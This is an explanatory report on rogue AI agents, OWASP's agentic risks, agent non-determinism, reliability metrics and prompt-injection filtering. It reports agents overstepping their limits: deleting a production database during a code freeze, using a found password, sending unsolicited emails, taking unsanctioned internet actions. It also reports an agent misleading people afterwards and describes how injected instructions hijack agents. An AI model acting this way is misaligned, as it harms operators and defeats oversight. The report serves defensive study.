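# Rogue AI agents and misplaced human trust in them

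## What an agent is, and what counts as rogue behaviour or misplaced trust

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, decides step by step which actions to take towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or an email sender. Once an organisation gives an agent real work, the agent can do something nobody authorised while appearing to work normally. The person relying on it can also believe what it says, or approve what it proposes, without checking enough.

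### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its context, which is all the text supplied to it: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of the agent's actions so far and their results. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent, and notes that responding to a single message can involve hundreds of tool calls.

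ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a programmer who types "fix the bug in the auth module". The agent might read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting problem and test once more. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, rather than following a preset order, while the harness runs the commands and manages the permissions. This split matters for safety because the model can only propose an action. The harness performs it, so that is also where somebody can refuse it.

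In a fixed workflow, by contrast, a programmer has written the steps in advance: query the ledger, add up the totals, fill in the template, email the result to the finance director. One step may call a language model to draft a paragraph, but the draft doesn't affect which step comes next, and a reviewer can list every route through the program before it runs. An agent's execution path, the sequence of steps it takes in one run, is determined only during the run and can differ between runs of the same task.

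Fixed programs go wrong too. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty deployment left old code running on one server. Every trade was technically valid. The engineers had a specific piece of code to find and remove, but there may be no such code when an agent goes wrong.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

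A company might ask an agent to prepare its quarterly report. The agent can read customer and financial records, fetch web pages, run code and send email. When it works as intended, it retrieves the revenue figures, looks up exchange rates, runs a script to draw the charts and emails a draft to the finance director.

Each of those tools can do more than the task requires. The query tool that returns revenue totals can also return customers' names and bank details. The email sender works for any address, and the code runner can delete any file it can write to. The agent's authorised scope is the set of actions and systems that its operator meant it to use for the task. Its technical ability is everything its credentials and tools permit. Access permissions record only the technical ability, and often the operator has not written down the scope.

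*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) measures an agent's ability separately from its adherence to limits. Its 30 tasks are in penetration testing, where a client hires someone to attack the client's systems and the contract names which systems may be attacked. In each task, the agent can reach the objective only by going outside the stated scope. The agent attempts the task once with no scope, which measures ability, and once with a scope in plain language, which measures adherence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points above it on adherence. Two models are too few to show that abler models generally keep to their limits better, but the result does mean that an operator can't infer one score from the other.

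### The two OWASP entries

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community of security specialists under a nonprofit foundation, and its guidance is free. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that OWASP's top-ten lists have become a common baseline in corporate security programmes. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list. Two of them cover the subjects of this report: human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

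John Sotiropoulos chaired the work and Keren Katz co-led it. The press release from OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is therefore a considered expert judgement informed by incidents, not a measurement of how often each risk occurs, and some of the contributors sell defences against the risks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the list useful for design and testing but objects that it stops at ten risks, gives little detail on how attacks show up and is hard to turn into controls. That assessment seems fair, because the list identifies problems better than it specifies controls.

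ASI09 is the easier entry to define. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list, describes confident, polished explanations that led human operators to approve harmful actions. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slide deck *Agentic Security* (2026), a corrupted entry in an assistant's memory influences its check of the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, emphasises authority bias, the habit of deferring to whoever seems to be the expert.

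Sotiropoulos's slides on the entry describe attackers exploiting the user's trust, though one opens with a broader description of users who trust an agent's recommendations or explanations too much. The broader description is more useful, so human-agent trust exploitation here means harm that arises because a person relies on an agent's output or advice more than it deserves, whether or not an attacker arranged it. A finance operator who approves a bad payment because the agent miscalculated loses the same money as one deceived by an attacker.

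Descriptions of ASI10 conflict. A summary slide by Sotiropoulos, marked as a release candidate, refers to "compromised or malicious agents". A later slide in the same deck describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and lists behavioural drift among the causes. The launch post describes misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and does not mention an attacker. Paraphrases by others differ in the same way. Auth0, which sells login software, mentions only compromised agents, while Microsoft includes agents that drift, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the entry only as misalignment.

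OWASP's own example strongly suggests that an agent can be rogue without being compromised. Both the launch post and the slides illustrate ASI10 with an incident at Replit, a platform on which people build software by describing what they want. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent there deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Sotiropoulos adds that the agent had generated a maintenance task for itself and gave misleading responses afterwards. Neither account mentions an attacker, so if rogue agents had to be compromised, ASI10 would exclude the incident its own leaders chose to explain it.

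The same example counts against the narrower reading of ASI10 in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026). The paper takes ASI10 to require persistent, undetected operation across an environment, and so does not apply it to coding agents on a single system. It is more sensible to define a rogue agent broadly, as one that acts outside its authorised scope while appearing to work normally, whether because of an attack, an error or its own pursuit of a goal.

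Snyk also says the entry focuses on what happens after an agent has diverged, whatever the cause. An injected instruction that redirects an agent belongs under ASI01, agent goal hijack, and the misbehaviour that continues afterwards belongs under ASI10. In practice, one event can receive several labels. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to 451 records.

### Four cases under one word

That definition is broad enough to cover agents with quite different faults. Before OWASP's list appeared, Trend Micro, another security company, had divided "rogue AI" into malicious, accidental and subverted kinds. The malicious kind, which an attacker installs for their own purposes, can be left out here because it does what its operator wants. The remaining cases divide more usefully into four kinds.

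The agent may have been hijacked. While gathering market data, the reporting agent fetches a web page containing an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, and it complies. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in its input as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool result. Planted text can also change the agent's understanding of its scope without giving an order. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of whether agents keep to what their users authorised, includes forged policies and approvals that do this.

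An agent can also go rogue by mistake, for example by overwriting a quarter's records because it took the live database for a test copy. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) classes this as harmful unintended behaviour, which it attributes to internal limitations such as faulty reasoning. A wrong total in the report is also an error, but it doesn't make the agent rogue, because adding up totals was its job. The wrong total can still do damage if the director believes it. Sometimes the operator makes the mistake of giving the agent too broad a mandate, such as "resolve all complaints", an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026).

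An overreaching agent pursues its assigned goal but takes steps it wasn't authorised to take. For example, the reporting agent might be unable to open one region's ledger, find an administrator's password in an old script, and use it. *Sapien* (2026) cites a real case in which a web-browsing agent got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour, and applies the term only when the request was harmless and the agent could have completed it without exceeding its scope.

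How much overreach an evaluator finds depends heavily on how the request is worded. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs. Deleting the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised the overeager rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. Although this is only one product on one benchmark, the result suggests that the agent relied on that sentence instead of inferring the limits from the task. Stating the scope evidently helps, so a test that always states it will underestimate how often an agent overreaches when its users leave it out.

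The last case is an agent that pursues a goal its operator did not set. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from overreach using the example of an agent that is assigned to fix a storage overflow and deletes the production database. If the agent was still trying to free up space, it overreached, because it kept its objective but took an action far beyond what that objective allowed. If it had abandoned the storage problem and was trying to destroy data, its objective had changed.

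The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a log records the deletion but not the objective, so an investigator has to infer the objective from the surrounding steps and any reasoning the model wrote out. Other researchers also draw the line in different places. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies as goal misalignment every case in which an agent satisfies the letter of a request but violates its implicit constraints. A single incident can also move from one category to another. In a fictional scenario from Snyk, an indexing agent reads a planted memo that looks like ordinary product guidance, and from then on it ranks documents by how often people open them, so security advisories drop out of the search results. The incident starts as a hijacking, but months later the agent appears to be pursuing a goal of its own.

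### Why the cause matters

The controls that can work depend on the cause of the behaviour. Screening web pages for hostile instructions can help against hijacking, but it won't stop an agent from confusing two databases. Backups and read-only access do more against simple errors like that. To control overreach, an operator needs a written scope and a check outside the model that enforces it. If the agent may be pursuing some other goal, its own account of its work is no longer good evidence, so the operator needs independent records, as well as a way to switch the agent off. Withholding tools and access that the task doesn't need limits the damage in all of these cases, so it is a sensible first step for an operator who can't tell which one to expect.

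Testing has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026 and found 92 safety failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. They then examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of which begin with an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass every one without being tested for the kind of failure that occurred at Replit.

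The figure of 92 includes physical machines that involve no language model. The registry's own breakdown lists 38 such failures, 34 of them harmful, in generative systems where the agent itself acted. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, stress that the counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The counts are still enough to establish that these failures can happen without an attacker.

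### Where the two entries meet

Suppose the reporting agent can't send anything outside the firm until the finance director clicks "approve". A hijacked agent then needs her approval, as does an overreaching one that has decided an outside consultant should check the figures. The agent writes the request, chooses what to mention and supplies the reasons, and she may have little other information. If she approves, investigators who later open the log will find her name beside the transfer. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this arrangement, in which the agent steers the decision while the person performs the final, auditable action.

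A rogue agent doesn't always need a person's approval to act. The one at Replit issued several consequential commands that nobody had individually approved. In other cases, the AI system only produces output and a person acts on it. The registry holds 36 records of this kind, and 31 of them ended in real harm, though again these are events that somebody thought worth disclosing. The registry provides almost no evidence about whether approval steps worked for generative systems. Only 2 of the 25 records of such systems acting behind an approval step involved real harm, but 23 of the 25 were researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, where harm is rare by design.

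## How far an agent's behaviour varies, and how to measure it

An agent may take different steps each time it runs the same task. This non-determinism undermines the usual way of approving software, in which a tester runs the program, sees it behave correctly and expects the same behaviour in service. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time because there is "no single behavior to verify". They are right that no single path can represent the agent, but a tester can run it many times and estimate how often it succeeds or breaks a rule. The estimate is useful as long as the tester knows what changed between the runs.

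### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a component called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a simplified customer-support agent with four possible next moves. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that picks at random in those proportions will refuse about one customer in 50, even though the model computed identical scores for all of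 them. Halving the temperature cuts the refusals to roughly one in a thousand.

The picks are pseudorandom. An algorithm generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same picks. At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. The output of commercial model services still varies with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, though an operator might reasonably expect either setting to make an agent repeatable.

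The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds (*LLM-42*, 2026). In a paper quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing server load as the main reason output varies at temperature zero. An agent's next action can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

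*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that these tiny rounding differences change a token only when two candidates are almost tied for first place. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with thousands of fixed-seed requests and found that outputs diverged at only a small number of token positions. But one different token can change the rest of the output, because the model chooses each later token based on the text before it.

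Engineers can remove this source of variation by replacing the processor's low-level routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the software behind model services has begun to adopt these routines. *DiFR* (2025) points out that they give identical results only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same, and large services often mix several types of chip. Companies can control these conditions when they run their own model, but usually not when they rent one.

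Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent perform worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times for each configuration. The overall scores varied from run to run at least as much at temperature zero as at the models' recommended settings. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Zero is a sensible setting for tracking down a fault, but it seems a poor safety measure.

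All of this concerns a model that reads the same text twice, which a working agent seldom does. The agent preparing a quarterly report looks up exchange rates on a web page that changes daily. Between runs, a colleague may add a row to the ledger. A request to the customer database may time out, so the harness tries again. If the agent keeps notes between runs, it starts the next report with text it didn't have for the last one. Hydari and Iqbal observe that the two runs then happen under different conditions, and fixing the random seed can't stop a web page from changing.

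A provider may also replace the agent's model with a newer version, or keep the model and change the servers and software that run it. *Verifying LLM Inference* notes that even copies of the same openly published model have performed differently at different providers. The operator may not learn of such a change until the agent behaves differently.

An investigator can separate these causes if the log records everything the model read, including tool results, and everything it wrote. Suppose the agent emailed the wrong person. If the model repeats the mistake almost every time it is rerun on the recorded text, something in that text probably caused it. If the mistake appears once in 50 reruns, random sampling is the more likely cause, and all the successful runs carried the same risk.

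### How one changed word becomes a different action

An agent can plan flexibly without being unpredictable. Flexibility requires only that the next step depend on what the agent has read so far. With a temperature of zero, fixed hardware and tools that always return the same results, a flexible agent could take the same path every time. People often attribute an agent's unpredictability to its planning, and Kaptein and colleagues come close to this when they call non-determinism constitutive of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Hydari and Iqbal make a point similar to the one here about models that reason at length before answering. They note that the reasoning is more generated text, and that the model does not explore random lines of thought behind it. Some products do generate several plans and choose between them, but a separate program around the model arranges that.

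Planning turns small differences in text into different actions. In one run, the reporting agent might ask the database for customers whose status is "active", and in another for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different revenue totals, which the model reads on its next pass. If the larger total looks odd beside last quarter's figure, the agent may open individual customer records to find out why, which it never does in the other run. In a chatbot, the same small change would only have altered the wording of a sentence.

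Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same programming task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. They counted any difference in the text, however trivial, so their measure exaggerates how soon the agents began to act differently.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared actions instead. Six models, now a generation or more old, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools that the agents called had an average similarity of 0.87. Agreement on the arguments, the details passed to each tool such as a search term or a recipient, averaged only 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, but they had few later steps in which to diverge,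 since even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls.

Yagubyan regards variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict failure, whereas variation in the choice of tools did. That is fair for searches and date formats, but it is a risky rule for judging whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, since emailing a report to the finance director and emailing it to an outside consultant use the same tool and differ only in an argument. The study's more useful finding for an operator is that agreement on arguments was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for precise ones, a larger difference than switching between models made.

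Small chances of divergence at each step add up over a long run. Suppose two runs that have matched so far always have a 98% chance of taking the same next step. The chance that they match for all 50 steps is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. To match 95% of the time, they would need about a 99.9% chance of agreeing at each step. These figures only indicate the scale of the effect, because the real chance of agreement varies, and runs are more likely to separate at an open choice than at a routine one. Separation isn't harmful in itself, since two routes can lead to the same correct report. But on these figures, if a manager approves an agent after reading one good 50-step run, the next run will probably take a different path.

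*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks spanning several applications and least on simple operations within one application. The paper attributes this to the greater number of decision points in complex tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task, an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 in their best runs, but Qwen did not repeat that score in its other runs. These results illustrate the variation, but three runs each are too few to rank the models.

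### Why a repeatable agent can still surprise

If an operator removes every source of variation described so far, the agent will take the same path whenever it reads exactly the same text. Its behaviour on any other text remains unknown until somebody tries it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of just 20 tokens. When two actions are nearly tied, rewording the request can change which one the agent chooses as easily as a rounding difference can.

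Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive agents are to the wording of a request in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave agents based on 15 models five paraphrases of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Some models lost much more accuracy than others when the wording changed, although most coped well with failing tools and renamed data fields. The newest models handled paraphrases modestly better, but an operator who tests only one wording of each request will miss the problem.

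The data in a task can affect an agent's success as much as the wording. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) took 33 operations in ServiceNow, a platform for running company services, and made ten versions of each with different records and values. An agent that worked by typing commands completed all ten versions in 69.4% of cases for catalogue requests and 55.0% for creating forms. It never completed all ten in any category that required reading or computing a displayed value. The test did not isolate the effect of the data, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of those failures. Even so, an operator who had tried only one version of each operation would have greatly overestimated the agent's reliability.

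### Measuring consistency with pass^k

If each run of a task succeeds with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, eight in a row succeed with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a measure on this idea. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

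C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test five drafts of a function and keep the one that works, but a company can't make five payments and keep the best.

An estimate of pass^8 should be based on many tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be about 17%. The formula is unbiased, but with ten trials of one task it can only return 100%, 20%, 2.2% or zero, so a figure for a single task is too coarse to act on.

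An agent's reliability can also vary between tasks. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If every task were equally hard, pass^8 would be only about 2% (0.61^8). It was higher because the agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

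An operator should want to know how consistently an agent succeeds at each task, as well as its average success rate. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an average success rate of 0.9 and a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) of 0.9. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task has the same average but a pass^8 of 0.43. The operator can identify the tasks the first agent fails and avoid assigning them to it, but the second agent may fail on any task.

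Current models differ in how consistently they complete the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software, and ran each task 20 times. They graded each run by checking the final state of the company's records. Claude Opus 5 had the best average success rate, 66.5%, about nine points above Kimi-K3, an open model, at 57.4%. But Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%, a gap of about thirty points that a buyer comparing only the averages would miss. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded at least once on about 89% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%.

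Pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at the same job. If an agent instead faces eight different jobs drawn at random from the same mix, its chance of completing all of them is its average success rate to the eighth power, no matter how difficulty varies across the jobs. For Claude Opus 5 on these tasks, that chance is about 4%.

Other tests in 2026 found similar gaps with fewer repetitions. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks and in all three on 58.8%, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three from the first measure to the second. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of their programming tasks on average, but 49.1% in all five attempts.

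More capable agents are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where possible, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All 15 models scored low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The small number of runs is unlikely to explain the low scores, because using only five runs tends to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

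A high consistency score doesn't show whether an agent is right. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash was perfectly consistent in one category because it failed all 18 tasks on all three attempts. Only 2 of the 13 agents tested completed any task in that category on all three attempts.

Some of the inconsistency in these studies comes from the tests rather than the agent. In τ-bench and in the test by Li and colleagues, another language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time. This is realistic, but it means the agent doesn't face identical conversations. The tests can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and they used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those 26, but consistency did not reliably improve, so bad grading doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

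Not every failed run is a rogue one. In the test by Li and colleagues, 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures were mainly due to poor handling of tools, typically a failure to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup. Only 2.0% were mainly wrong changes to the records, against 8.3% for GPT-5.4, whose average success rate was nearly the same. That is about 0.7% of all runs for Claude Opus 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.4. The true shares could be higher, because each failed run received only one label. An operator worried about damage would find this difference more informative than either model's success rate, but would have to count wrong changes separately to see it.

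### Testing for rare violations

Many of the actions an operator most wants to rule out are so rare that a typical test won't produce any. If an agent leaves its authorised scope in a proportion p of its runs, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

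With 122 clean runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3/122, or about 2.5%. The true rate may well be far lower, but an operator who plans 1,000 runs a day can't rule out 25 violations a day from that test. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

In an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%, so even with ten violations the rate is uncertain by about a factor of three. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those ten runs, but 19/122 would not be a meaningful rate here because the calculation requires independent events, and an agent that has left its scope once may well do so again in the same run.

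These calculations also assume that every run involves the same model and the same mix of tasks, but the institute's runs covered seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), and two challenges, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. One model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. The 8.2% is therefore the rate for the pooled runs, not for any particular model. An even split would have given each model about 17 runs, and a model that took no such actions in 17 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

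The measured violation rate also depends on the mix of tasks tested. An overall rate of 1% could mean 1% on every task, or 10% on the month-end work that makes up a tenth of the agent's job and zero on the rest. In the second case, a tester who leaves out month-end work could record a rate of zero. If the operator knows which tasks give access to money or customer data, it makes sense to test those separately, with enough runs of each to set an upper limit on its violation rate.

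Runs are no longer independent if one saves a note to memory or alters a shared database, because the next run then starts from a different state, and a single bad note can cause a string of violations. Li and colleagues avoided this by restoring the original records before every attempt.

They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping the 20 runs of each together, because runs of the same task resemble each other much more than runs of different tasks do. The standard error for Claude Opus 5 was 1.9 percentage points. If all 10,140 of its runs had been independent, it would have been about 0.5. The runs gave about as much information on the average success rate as 600 independent ones. A supplier that advertises thousands of clean test runs should therefore also say how many different tasks they covered.

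### When the conditions change

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation among runs like those in the test. Suppose the reporting agent has completed 3,000 clean runs, which puts its violation rate below about 0.1%. The company then moves its ledger to a new system and the old password stops working. None of the 3,000 runs involved a locked ledger, so the test can't show whether the agent will stop and report the problem or look for another way in, however many times the company repeats it.

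Most models performed about as well as before when Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields, changed date formats and renamed parameters. But they acknowledge that these were only a subset of the changes that agents meet in practice. They recommend tests that generate new variations instead of repeating a fixed set, and fresh tests as databases and tools change. *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, adds that operators should compare an agent's tool calls and outputs in service with a recorded baseline, so that they notice a shift before it causes a visible failure. This works only if they recorded the baseline while the agent was behaving well.

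Comparing an agent before and after a change also requires repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of identical agents on identical tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs. If a new model scores three points higher in a single run, the difference may be due to chance. The average can also stay the same when the agent has become better at one job and worse at another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task repeatedly under both conditions and compares the results task by task. For the reporting agent, this could show that a new model draws better charts but has started sending the draft to the wrong people.

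## What input filtering stops, and what it cannot see

Testers can't try an agent on every text it might read, so operators also try to control what it reads. An input filter checks text before the model reads it and blocks or removes anything that looks hostile. Filters stop many attacks and are inexpensive to run. But an agent can leave its authorised scope without having read anything hostile, and some violations consist of steps that are individually harmless.

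### How a filter works

The attacker in a prompt injection may be the application's user, as Anthropic notes in its guidance for developers, but in an indirect injection the user is honest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's CV. The candidate has added a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend them for the job. The employer's request is harmless, so a filter that checks only the request will find nothing wrong.

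The simplest filter compares text with a list of known attack phrases. This is fast, but it recognises only attacks already on its list, as *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) points out. Other filters use a classifier trained to estimate whether a passage contains an injected instruction, or ask a general language model to judge. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also covers methods that change the text instead of rejecting it, such as putting markers around outside material so the model is less likely to mistake it for instructions. All of these methods work only on the text and take no account of the agent's memory or tools.

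An agent needs a filter inside its loop because it keeps reading new text as it works. Anthropic recommends screening each tool's raw output with a small, fast model and passing that output to the agent only if the model detects no injection attempt. This check delays every tool call. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that a check adding seconds to each call would make an interactive agent unusable, so developers have to balance accuracy against speed.

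False alarms also add up over a run. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless tool results, an agent that reads 30 of them has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of losing at least one, which it may have needed to finish the job.

### What filters achieve

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured both the protection filtering gives and its drawbacks. They tested an agent based on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which tool results may contain planted instructions. The defences included a detector that flags suspected injections and a sanitiser, a language model that receives the user's task and the tool's output, removes suspicious instructions and passes on the rest.

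| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the work the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The sanitiser did much better, probably because the agent could carry on with a cleaned page instead of losing the page. An operator still shouldn't expect zero successful attacks in service. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the perfect score partly to weak attacks in the test, and they propose stronger ones. In a second benchmark, the sanitiser cut successful attacks from 68.8% to 16.3%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded involved actions that looked harmless, which the sanitiser lets through by design.

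Some safeguards stop far more attacks than others. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against models operating a web browser. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

Models have also become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the tested ones. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5%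 against Claude Opus 4.8.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that in tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attacker had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer should therefore ask which tools the tested agent had and how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

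SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that published filters have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Filters still help, because most hostile text on the web isn't tailored to one company's filter. An operator should expect a filter to reduce the number of bad runs, and plan for some attacks to get through.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar cure for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

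Everything in an agent's context, including a fetched web page, reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers around the web page can make the model less likely to obey instructions in it, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. A language model used as a filter has the same weakness, because it also has to read the hostile text. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The later results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that training can make successful injections rare without creating a separate channel for instructions.

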